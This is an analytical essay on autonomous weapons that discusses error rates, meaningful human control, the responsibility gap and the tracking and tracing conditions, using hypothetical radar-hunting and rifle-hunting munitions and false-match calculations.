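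Applying the standard requires knowing how often a weapon attacks the wrong people, which manufacturers' accuracy figures do not show. In 2023 Heller relied on two such figures, both close to 95 per cent. Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that one figure came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Even if a weapon were 95 per cent accurate in combat, most of the people it attacked could be the wrong ones. Suppose the rifle hunter searches a valley with 1,000 people, of whom 20 are armed fighters, and its software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It will pick out 0.95 × 20 = 19 fighters and 0.05 × 980 = 49 other people, so nearly three-quarters of those it would attack are people it should leave alone. Soldiers who made errors at the same rate would do no better.

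The number of attacks matters as well. If soldiers carry out 100 attacks and one in ten harms civilians, there are 10 harmful attacks. Machines might halve that rate, but because they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, commanders might order 400 attacks, 20 of which would harm civilians. More attacks could also end a war sooner, so a proper comparison would have to cover whole campaigns. It might even have to cover the number of wars, because democracies may go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, though he adds that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect.

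The figures for human soldiers are no easier to obtain. Larry Lewis, an analyst whom Renic and Schwarz cite, found that US forces in Afghanistan caused close to half of their civilian casualties by misidentifying targets. This suggests that perfect identification could have prevented up to half of those casualties, but it does not give an error rate, because we do not know how many targets the troops identified correctly.

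The international lawyer Marta Bo therefore objects that Heller has no clear benchmark for human decisions. Heller answers that psychologists have studied errors under stress in experiments where nobody is killed, and that armies have extensive statistics on soldiers' shooting accuracy. The experiments do suggest that soldiers in combat will make many mistakes, but they cannot be used to predict how many a particular unit will make in a particular town. Shooting accuracy is relevant because stray bullets kill civilians, but it doesn't show whether the soldier aimed at the right person.

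Recent fighting has not filled the gap in the evidence. Heller, citing a 2024 *New York Times* report, says Ukraine already uses autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. The passage he quotes describes software that steered a quadcopter after it had locked on to a target, which is a different task from recognising whether someone is a combatant. The July 2026 strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia cannot establish an error rate because it is a single case, and the operators had sent the drone there.

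In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by attacking civilians with small drones in Kherson province. The operators could see their victims on live video and had the chance to reconsider that Leveringhaus wants to preserve, but they still hunted them. Replacing the operators with autonomous drones would not necessarily have helped the civilians, because commanders who wanted to terrorise Kherson could have given the drones a target profile that included anyone on the street.

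To compare autonomous and piloted drones fairly, researchers would need to know how many attacks each type made on similar targets and how many of those attacks hit civilians. They would also need to know the units' orders, or they might mistake a cruel policy for bad software.

### Heller's charge and the history of cold violence

Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees the world accurately, understands it rationally, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that nobody is like this, least of all in combat. People cling to their first estimate, notice whatever confirms it and rely on stereotypes, and lack of sleep makes this worse. An officer who expects a rocket launcher may mistake a passing lorry loaded with pipes for one. Heller concluded that humans are the main obstacle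 to compliance with humanitarian law.

Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller in turn of inventing an idealised machine. They cite the systems theorist Stafford Beer, who thought people should judge a system's purpose by its results rather than its makers' hopes. A real weapon has learned from limited and sometimes unsuitable data, and Schwarz and Renic expect small differences between its training and the battlefield to cause harmful errors. This is a serious criticism of Heller's forecast, but it does not affect his standard, since a weapon that made such errors too often would fail it.

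Their more original argument is in *Crimes of Dispassion*, published in 2023. Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and hatred. But they point out that many of the worst crimes in history were cold and well organised, and they believe that autonomous weapons will encourage cruelty of this kind. They take their explanation from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

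- *Authorisation*: people feel less responsible when a legitimate authority has approved the violence. Renic and Schwarz think that soldiers will treat a complex machine as such an authority.
- *Routinisation*: an organisation divides the killing into small technical tasks, so that fewer people have occasion to ask whether it is right.
- *Dehumanisation*: people stop seeing the victims as human. A weapon that represents people as patterns of data encourages this, and Kelman thought that those who carry out the violence lose some of their own humanity too.

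Renic and Schwarz illustrate the argument with cases from several wars. In the Second Boer War, British forces measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the body count, which put pressure on troops to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and almost anyone in local dress could become a suspect. In the American drone campaigns after 2001, officials at first said they were targeting confirmed top-level terrorists, but the standards slipped as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the programme had started to create "the illusion that it is not war". Renic and Schwarz discuss genocide as the extreme case, but they do not claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to it.

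These examples support the claim that organisations can wear down people's restraint, and they expose a gap in Arkin's argument. He compares a robot with a frightened or furious soldier, but neither emotion explains the body count, which was a management policy that a robot would not have refused to carry out.

However, none of these forces used autonomous weapons. People fired the shots in Vietnam and launched the missiles from American drones, so we cannot tell from this history what effect removing them would have. It also gives little reason to hope that the person who carries out an attack will hold back. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that there are many accounts of how intimate and distressing the strikes could be. If the people closest to the killing were the ones still troubled by it, an autonomous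 weapon would remove those people. That is a good argument for keeping them, but it would be much stronger with evidence that their distress led them to refuse or question strikes.

Software could also limit the slide in targeting standards. A unit's idea of who looks suspicious can change without anyone deciding to change it, but a target profile is written down, and a force could require a lawyer's approval before anyone broadened it. A force at war might not keep to that procedure.

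### Heller's answer in 2025

In a 2025 reply to his critics, Heller accepted some of their points about technology but very few about people. He agreed that nobody should simply trust manufacturers' claims and that a state must review its own weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. But he argued that the objections about poor data and unrealistic testing also apply to soldiers, because no exercise can prepare a recruit for every situation or make him believe that he is about to die. An autonomous weapon, he argued, doesn't need to experience fear in training because it will not feel any in battle, and it can train on far more simulated situations because it does not need to eat or sleep.

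Heller also complained that Schwarz and Renic had offered no evidence that anyone can train biases out of soldiers. The Iraq training study partly fills this gap, since it found less reported abuse after a single short session. But that session dealt with attitudes and conduct, and nothing in the study suggests that soldiers got better at telling fighters from civilians. Heller's argument is therefore stronger for mistakes of perception than for cruelty.

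Heller argued that the law's central rules follow a "machine logic". They mostly divide people and things into two classes by what an observer can see, such as a uniform, a tank or a pair of raised hands. He says this makes it possible for soldiers to obey them. He allows for exceptions, and gives two boys playing with toy guns as a case that needs human judgement. The description fits a naval battle well but fits badly where fighters wear civilian clothes, and it does not cover proportionality, which has no visible marker.

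Heller then asked why fighting by people who understand death should be less violent than fighting by machines that don't. He thought Schwarz and Renic had simply assumed that it would be. They had called his optimism about machines an article of faith, and he said the same of their "anthropo-optimism". The criticism is unfair to *Crimes of Dispassion*, which does propose a mechanism and supports it with historical cases. But he was right that they had not said what evidence would change their minds. For his part, he wrote that he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if autonomous weapons can never comply with the law better than soldiers do.

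### What better evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is factual. Researchers could in theory find out how often soldiers spare a lawful target, how often a given weapon misidentifies people in a given setting, whether commanders order more attacks once they have such weapons, and whether the weapons' operators become more callous. Heller and his critics disagree about all of these questions except perhaps the first. He has no more data on that one than they do.

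If the answers all favoured the machines, Heller would want armies to use them, and he expects that Sparrow, whose objection gives some weight to consequences, would change his mind too. Asaro would not, because he never based his case on performance. Renic and Schwarz probably would not either. They believe that the affront to human dignity lies in the process that selects the target, whatever effect the strike has. They also object that machines lack the capacity to weigh a person's moral worth, which soldiers have even when they fail to use it. Better results cannot answer that objection, so a defender of the weapons would have to show that it is mistaken or that the lives saved matter more.

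Heller's choice of what to count also involves an implicit moral judgement. He wants to minimise civilian casualties and unnecessary suffering among combatants, and he treats compliance with humanitarian law as the best available means to both, though he admits that the law authorises as much violence as it restrains. Killing the German in the bath was lawful, so a machine that shot every such man would still comply with the law, and Heller expects sparing them to do more harm than good. Leveringhaus would count each of those deaths as a loss that needs justifying, even if very few civilians were killed.

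## What meaningful human control is supposed to require

Heller would allow an army to use a weapon based on how well it performs. Many opponents of autonomous weapons want an assurance that does not depend on performance, and since 2013 they have usually called it meaningful human control. Richard Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" that year. He runs Article 36, a British non-profit that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

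Moyes meant the phrase as a negotiating tool. Heather Roff, who began working with him on the idea in 2014, recalls in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a "political concept", designed to get states to discuss a ban. Article 36 describes it as a way to structure a debate. The organisation accepts that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful", since each leaves open how much control is enough. This openness helped the phrase spread, but it also lets governments endorse meaningful human control while wanting different things. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) still calls the concept relatively vague and contested in law, citing Robbins (2023) among others.

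### Control over each attack

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, build the idea on two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.
2. Someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense.

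People therefore need some control over the use of force, and that control must be more than nominal. Everything between the two extremes is left to negotiation. The claim about force without control is also a statement of common opinion, with no reason given for it. To persuade someone who does not share that opinion, an opponent of autonomous weapons still needs an argument about judgement, respect or mercy.

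Article 36 chose the word "attacks" because humanitarian law gives duties to the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must verify the objective, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances require. A machine runs a process rather than applying these rules, and a commander judging whether an attack is lawful has to anticipate what that process will do. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next until a person has made a new legal judgement.

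How much human judgement is required depends on what counts as one attack. The advocacy group Article 36 accepts that an attack can include several strikes on several objects, but wants each attack to be limited in space and time. Suppose a commander sends one radar-hunting weapon over one ridge for an hour. She can find out what is on the ridge and weigh the likely harm. If she sends fifty over a province for a month and calls that one attack too, she makes a single judgement about a month of strikes. The campaign might look acceptable as a whole even though several of the strikes were unlawful. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will gradually stretch the meaning of "attack" until the law requires little human judgement.

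This argument does not depend on how well the machines work, so better sensors would not answer it. But it only establishes what the present law assumes, and someone who thinks machines should take over the judgement could propose changing the law. Article 36 also concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose narrow limits on what an autonomous weapon may do, which is one reason it wants states to adopt an explicit requirement.

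### Four elements of control

Roff and Moyes next consider what gives people control over technology in general. They list four elements, each with its own purpose:

- *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology* lets users know what they are launching. Reliability includes failing safely, so a radar hunter with a broken seeker should ditch in an empty field instead of diving at the nearest signal. Transparency lets an operator find out why the weapon did what it did.
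- *Accurate information for the user* about the intended outcome, the technology and the context lets a commander judge whether to attack at all. The crew needs to know which radars matter, which signals the munition will match and who lives nearby.
- *Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention* keep the attack tied to the facts. Information goes out of date, so someone must launch while it still holds, and there must be some way to stop the weapon if circumstances change.
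- *Accountability to a certain standard* identifies who has to answer for the outcome. It also gives people a reason to be careful beforehand, including those who built the weapon or supplied the information.

Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three periods: before a war, when engineers design the weapon and armies buy it and train with it; during attacks; and afterwards, when investigators look for whoever was at fault. They doubt that designers will build in human control unless someone outside the industry demands it.

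All four elements are matters of degree. For example, a crew has less control if the munition searches a larger area for longer, and a commander may know a lot about the weapon but little about the village below it. Article 36 admits that each element needs its own test of how much is enough, and that its list does not provide one. The list is useful for comparing two weapons, or two uses of the same weapon, but not for establishing that either is acceptable.

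The element of intervention is also weaker than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene in place of a person when events move too fast for people. A circuit that grounds the munition when it loses its position would qualify. Such a circuit prevents accidents, but it does not let anyone change their mind about a killing, which is what Leveringhaus wants.

By 2024 Roff thought much of the debate had misunderstood meaningful human control. In her view the control that matters is a set of processes and rules that people create, and it has never meant physical control of the weapon. Nobody has complete physical control of any weapon after releasing it, whether a sling stone or a nuclear missile. She adds that an army that prefers older weapons because a person pulls the trigger can end up using an unguided mortar where a more accurate system would do less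 harm. Roff imagines an aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, selects a missile, fires it and flies home. Whether it satisfies meaningful human control depends on the rules for its use.

People can exercise some control over a weapon without pulling the trigger themselves, for example by setting rules before an aircraft's flight. But those rules cannot by themselves provide the new judgement that Article 36 wants for each attack. If the aircraft patrols for a week and engages whatever it classifies as a threat, its commander has judged the general policy but not the individual attacks.

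### A standard drawn from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start with weapons already in use. A fighter pilot may fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. At least thirty countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets; a person supervises these systems but doesn't approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre believe that people have meaningful control in all these cases.

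Horowitz and Scharre contrast a pilot who relies on a screen with someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person has no idea at what or why. The pilot may have no more time, but uses the information on the screen to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate. From such comparisons they derive three components of meaningful human control. First, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, operators must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers must have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed force must have trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively. The components are meant to secure legal accountability, moral responsibility and protection against weapons that run out of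 control.

Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro helped found. It required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They object that armies have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A definition that prohibits such old weapons would do little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons, and governments would not adopt it.

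The point about governments is probably right, but the comparison with the rock is weaker. A rock is in the air for two or three seconds, and the thrower can usually see where it is going. It hardly matters that he cannot call it back, because almost nothing can change before it lands. If a munition circles for six hours, a family could drive into the search area during that time. The longer a weapon operates after launch, the stronger the case for a recall link, even if older weapons such as catapults never had one.

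Roff and Moyes would want some means of stopping a radar-hunting munition on a long mission, while Horowitz and Scharre think requiring a way to abort is infeasible and would accept a trained crew that understands the munition's limits. Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether meaningful human control adds anything to the law of war or is only a way of complying with it. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank where both worked, told diplomats that it was taking no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary. If control is only a way of complying with the law, it would matter little for a hypothetical weapon that never broke the law, whereas Asaro and Leveringhaus need control to matter for reasons beyond compliance.

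### The responsibility gap

Both accounts include accountability because of an older worry about a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a harm a machine caused. Sparrow (2007) based an argument against autonomous weapons on this gap in *Killer Robots*, nine years before he made one based on respect.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

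The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns from experience may do things that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander who sent the aircraft seems more reasonable, since officers answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame an officer who did not control them. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. He likens such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

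The gap matters to Sparrow because he thinks the minimum respect we owe our enemies is that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. Courts also cannot enforce the rules of war without someone to prosecute. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks requiring a person to approve each strike would help only for a while, because combat is becoming too fast for people and enemies will attack the communication links. A pilot who fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile is already relying on the computer's judgement.

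Sparrow's argument does not cover every autonomous weapon. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, so a commander would be responsible for the radar hunter in the ordinary way. The responsibility gap he describes arises only when machines become autonomous in a more demanding sense. Battaglia, much like Bellaby, distinguishes moral autonomy from a system's operational capacities, and takes the distinction to support the view that machines should never have authority over life and death. The distinction also makes Sparrow's gap harder to establish, because a weapon that is autonomous only in the operational sense makes no choice of the kind that could relieve the commander of responsibility.

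Leveringhaus replies that the argument excuses the people who deploy the weapon far too easily. They launch it knowing that it is likely to do something unforeseen, which is also why he considers deploying it reckless. If the commander of the rifle hunter knows that it sometimes mistakes long objects for rifles, she has to justify exposing everyone in the area to that risk.

This reply makes her responsible for the risk, but not quite for what the machine did. Suppose she took every reasonable precaution, and the chance that the weapon would attack surrendering soldiers was one in 100,000. If it happens, she has done nothing blameworthy, and soldiers have died in circumstances that would otherwise call for a trial. But Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents occur in every war. He objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. If the chance were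 one in ten, such deaths would be typical, and a commander who knew the figure could hardly call the launch reasonable. A serious responsibility gap therefore arises only if a weapon often does terrible things that nobody who launches it has reason to expect. An untested learning system might be such a weapon, but then whoever approved it without testing is to blame.

Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. On one view in moral philosophy, permissibility depends on whether the target is liable to attack, so killing a liable soldier might be permissible even if nobody could answer for it. He adds that states can pay for the damage. The United States compensated the families of Afghans murdered by Robert Bales, a sergeant who had left his base without permission. Compensation matters to the families, but it does not establish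 who was at fault. It also would not help much if a general agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon did, because punishing the general could still be as unfair as Sparrow feared.

Other philosophers dispute different parts of the argument. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects its assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and suggests that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. According to Champagne, Peter Königs accepts that robots sometimes create responsibility gaps but does not consider them a problem.

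DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute in Hawaii, attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. This explanation fits the untested learning system well. It also implies that an armed force that creates a gap through the way it buys weapons and trains officers can close it by changing those practices.

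### Where tracking and tracing come from

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that would help designers prevent such gaps. Its account has become the most influential philosophical theory of meaningful human control. The account takes its structure from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of how people are responsible for ordinary actions.

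Fischer and Ravizza are *compatibilists*, meaning they think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes explain it. In their view, responsibility depends on the process in the person that leads to the act. This process must allow the person to recognise reasons for and against acting and respond to them in a sufficiently wide range of situations. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help an injured stranger, but his fear prevents him from acting on that reason. The process must also be the person's own, which it is not if someone has brainwashed them. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose to rely on the coin.

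Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the compatibilist account of responsibility from a person's mind to the technology the person uses, treating a weapon as part of the process through which people act. On this account, people can remain responsible after handing a decision to a machine, provided that the whole process, people and machines together, still responds to reasons and still belongs to somebody. If responsibility instead required a special human power to act free of prior causes, handing any decision to a machine might destroy it.

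The *tracking* condition replaces Fischer and Ravizza's requirement about reasons. A system under meaningful human control must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. To say what responding to a fact means, the two philosophers borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the fact in question is whether children are at the target. A detector tracks this fact if two statements are true:

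1. If there were no children there, the detector would not report any.
2. If there were children there, it would report them.

Both statements cover what would happen in other circumstances, as well as what does happen. A broken detector that never reports children gives the right answer on every empty ridge, but it fails the second test. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but in fact detected snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The philosophers expect designers to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they do not demand perfection.

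The *tracing* condition replaces the requirement that the process be the person's own. Moral philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who couldn't control her car when it crashed is still responsible, because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups of people. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Users should therefore check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible.

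### The two conditions applied to the radar hunter

Suppose a crew sends a radar-hunting munition over an empty stretch of desert for half an hour to stop enemy radars from guiding missiles at rescue helicopters. The munition's library contains only enemy radar signals, and it breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting. It could not detect a family camping beside a radar, but reconnaissance has just confirmed that nobody lives or travels there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to meet the tracking condition partly by arranging the surroundings, as when a city gives self-driving cars their own lanes. The commander has trained with the munition, knows that it cannot detect people and expects to answer for the result. The tracking and tracing conditions both appear to hold, although nobody can stop the munition after launch.

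Tracking fails if an allied army moves into the same desert with radars of the same model as the enemy's and nobody tells the commander. The munition detects an allied radar's signal and dives at it. She wanted to destroy *hostile* radars, but the munition tracked a kind of signal that usually came from hostile ones, much as the classifier tracked snow. Tracing still holds, because she knew that the munition could not distinguish an ally's radar from an enemy's of the same model, and she accepted responsibility for using it. An investigation might find that whoever failed to tell her about the allied army was at fault.

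Tracing can fail even when the munition does exactly what the crew wished. Suppose it destroys only enemy radars in the empty desert. Its programmers know that it cannot detect people, but they assume that commanders will take care of this and do not feel responsible for how anyone uses it. The commander accepts responsibility but believes, after a short briefing, that the munition avoids people by itself. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, which are understanding the weapon and accepting responsibility for its use. Nothing went wrong in this strike, but the commander may later launch the munition beside a village, believing that it will avoid the people there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe much the same pattern of divided knowledge and responsibility as a responsibility gap.

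The village example shows why tracing requires a person who is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to punish. The theory presents tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control but does not prove that they are sufficient, so a weapon that meets both might still not be under such control.

### Whose reasons the weapon must track

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, so long as they are human; they may be those of commanders, designers, legislators or others, depending on the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the surprising consequence that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it is used unlawfully. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because she wants the military advantage. They say that the weapon is under meaningful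 human control, since it does what she wants for the reasons she has, and she is plainly guilty.

This is a sensible result for a theory of responsibility, but it means that meaningful human control, on this account, does not protect anyone from a cruel commander. The two philosophers acknowledge that control is not sufficient for good conduct. However, the weapon counts as under meaningful human control only if the commander's reasons are the relevant ones. If the relevant reasons are those of the legislators who wrote the law, the same weapon fails the tracking condition. People who disagree about morality can therefore disagree about whether a weapon is under control, even when they agree on every fact about it.

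Veluwenkamp (2022), whom Kozlovski cites on this point, finds the word "reasons" ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what leads someone to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. The two can differ when people are mistaken. For example, a commander may want to destroy a radar because she believes it guides missiles, when the enemy actually handed it over to a civilian airport last week. Her belief gives her a motivating reason to attack, but the radar's civilian use is a normative reason not to.

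Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of responsibility it is based on does. A drug addict who cannot stop acts on a powerful desire, so her behaviour responds to her motives, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. By the same standard, a weapon that carries out its commander's mistaken wishes may fail to track normative reasons.

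This makes the unlawful attack harder to classify. The weapon served the commander's motives and did not respond to any of the good reasons against attacking, but it would be absurd to say that she had no control over a crime she planned. A defender of the theory could answer that the system includes the commander, who was able to respond to those reasons and chose not to. That answer seems right, but it means that the person who launches the weapon, rather than the weapon itself, must do much of the tracking.

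Veluwenkamp also argues that if tracking is supposed to play an important part in assigning responsibility, the theory is incompatible with moral views on which everybody has the same reasons. Many consequentialists, for example, think that if sparing a clinic would do the most good, that is a reason for the commander, the programmer and the enemy alike. A weapon that spares the clinic tracks all of their reasons equally, so tracking cannot help to show which of them is responsible for it. One solution would be to assign responsibility by tracing alone and use tracking only to judge how well the weapon responds to what matters. This would make the theory less unified, but designers could still use both tests.

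### How closely the weapon must track them

Kozlovski argues that *reasons underdetermination* threatens both tracking and tracing. It occurs when the reasons for and against an action do not make any one option best, which can happen even if everyone agrees on whose reasons count.

The radar beside the clinic may be such a case. One careful officer weighs three expected deaths against a safer route for aircraft and attacks. Another, equally careful and with the same information, holds back. If neither is mistaken, a weapon could do either and still respond to every relevant reason. The choice would then depend on something in its software, perhaps a threshold that an engineer picked arbitrarily. An officer who chooses between two defensible options at least commits herself to one, but the weapon would commit its commander to a choice that she never made and that her reasons did not require.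 A force could reduce this problem by having commanders set the threshold, though they would still set it without knowing about the clinic.

Such cases also complicate the question of who is responsible, which Kozlovski divides into three: who deserves blame or praise for an outcome, who has to explain it, and whose values it reveals. In Kozlovski's example, a hiring manager follows the advice of an accredited computer system without knowing that it discriminates against black women. Kozlovski reports an argument by Baum and colleagues (2022) that the manager is not to blame, because he had no access to the basis of the recommendation. A commander who relies on an officially approved weapon with a hidden flaw may be in a similar position. Leveringhaus's reply to the responsibility gap works best when the commander knows that the weapon is unpredictable, and less well when experts have assured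 her that it is predictable.

Kozlovski notes that the theory is deliberately vague about how well she must understand the weapon, so that it can apply to many kinds of system. She might need to know only how the weapon usually behaves, or she might need to know how it works inside. The difference is small for the radar hunter, because a list of signals explains most of what it does, but large for the rifle hunter, because even its makers cannot say exactly what it will classify as a rifle. If tracing requires knowledge of the internal logic, few learned systems would meet the requirement. If it requires only familiarity with typical behaviour, a commander could meet it and still be unprepared for untypical cases, when harm is most likely.

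### Control without an operator

Asaro argues that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control does not require anyone to be near the weapon in space or time, so a weapon with no operator after launch can remain under meaningful human control. They side in part with Roorda (2016), who argued that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching a weapon.

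But they think Roorda is too confident that present procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its supervisors are trained. An order that makes the general responsible does not give the general this knowledge. The philosophers also thought in 2018 that existing robotic systems could not respond to enough of the relevant reasons and facts to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings. They left open whether later weapons could, given better technology, better institutions and suitable missions.

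The most developed theory of meaningful human control therefore does not support a ban on all weapons without operators. It would allow the radar hunter over the empty desert and, for now, probably forbid the rifle hunter in a village. Campaigners who want a person behind every strike need a further argument. Leveringhaus offers one, which is that these weapons remove the power to reconsider.

The tracking condition might capture part of his objection. Suppose the rifle-hunting drone finds Orwell's half-dressed soldier, with a rifle on his back, and its commander would have spared him if she had seen him. Seeing him would have changed her reasons but not the drone's behaviour. If pity is one of the relevant moral reasons, the drone has failed to track it. If only the reasons recognised by the law of war are relevant, the drone has tracked them all, and the man's death is consistent with meaningful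 human control.

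## Setting limits for a particular weapon

A commander who accepts the tracking and tracing conditions still has to decide how large an area her weapon may search, for how long, and whether anyone may be living there. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC held a workshop on such questions in June 2019, with Asaro and Moyes among the participants. Drawing on the workshop, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that control requires the user to be reasonably certain what the weapon will do where it is used, and to exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack.

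The participants disagreed about whether technology could make limits unnecessary. Some thought a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user, while others thought the law requires human judgement in every attack, however sophisticated the weapon. But both sides accepted limits on the weapon, on its setting, and on the link between the weapon and the person supervising it.

### Limits on the weapon, its setting and its supervision

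Limits on the weapon determine what it may attack, how long it may operate and how much damage it can do. The radar hunter's crew could load the signals of a single type of air-defence radar instead of those of every enemy military transmitter. They could also choose a small warhead, cap the flight at thirty minutes and enter a list of hospitals and schools that the munition must not strike, although the list will omit any that opened after it was compiled. Designers can add a fail-safe, so that a munition that strays outside its area or exceeds its time turns back, shuts down or destroys itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites an early example, a 1907 convention that required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

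A force can limit the setting by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out while it operates. At sea and in the air, forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they put up fences and signs. Boulanin and colleagues note that fences and warnings did not protect civilians well enough from landmines, and that states went on to prohibit anti-personnel mines in 1997.

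How much a supervisor can see and how quickly the weapon responds depend heavily on hardware. The supervisor may see live video of the target and the street around it, or only a symbol on a radar screen. The delay before the weapon carries out an order can range from milliseconds to minutes. A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers three kilometres in a minute, so an order to abort may arrive after the strike.

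Tighter limits of one kind can partly make up for looser limits of another. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper on how states should review new weapons, suggests that a weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter operating time than one with a narrow profile. Reviewers would have to ask what else might fit the profile, including people. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* has the commander first learn about the weapon and the place, then use that knowledge to match the weapon to the target and control the setting. She can predict what will happen only after taking these steps.

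### Estimating the number of false matches

A simple formula illustrates the trade-off between profile and area:

expected false matches = area searched × lookalikes per square kilometre × false-match rate

Suppose the radar hunter searches 100 square kilometres, where civilian transmitters that resemble hostile radars occur at an average of 0.03 per square kilometre, or three in all. The munition mistakes 2 per cent of such lookalikes for targets, so the expected number of false matches is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The chance that it rejects all three is 0.98³, or about 94 per cent, so the chance of at least one false match is about 6 per cent.

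Suppose the rifle hunter searches 10 square kilometres of farmland and villages with 200 civilians per square kilometre, and its software wrongly classifies 0.5 per cent of them as carrying a rifle. These figures are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Area (sq km) | Lookalikes per sq km | False-match rate | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar hunter | 100 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.06 | About 6% |
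| Radar hunter | 10 | 0.03 | 2% | 0.006 | About 0.6% |
| Rifle hunter | 10 | 200 civilians | 0.5% | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The rifle hunter's software is a quarter as likely to misclassify any one lookalike. But over the same area it should produce more than 1,600 times as many false matches, because it has 2,000 civilians to classify. To reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.06, the commander would have to confine the weapon to a square about 245 metres on each side, or engineers would have to cut its error rate to about one in 33,000.

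The calculation assumes that the weapon checks every lookalike exactly once, that its errors are independent, and that nobody enters or leaves the area. It also counts matches rather than deaths. Each drone carries one charge, so ten false matches could lead to ten strikes only if the force sent at least ten drones. A drone that found a real target first would make no further matches.

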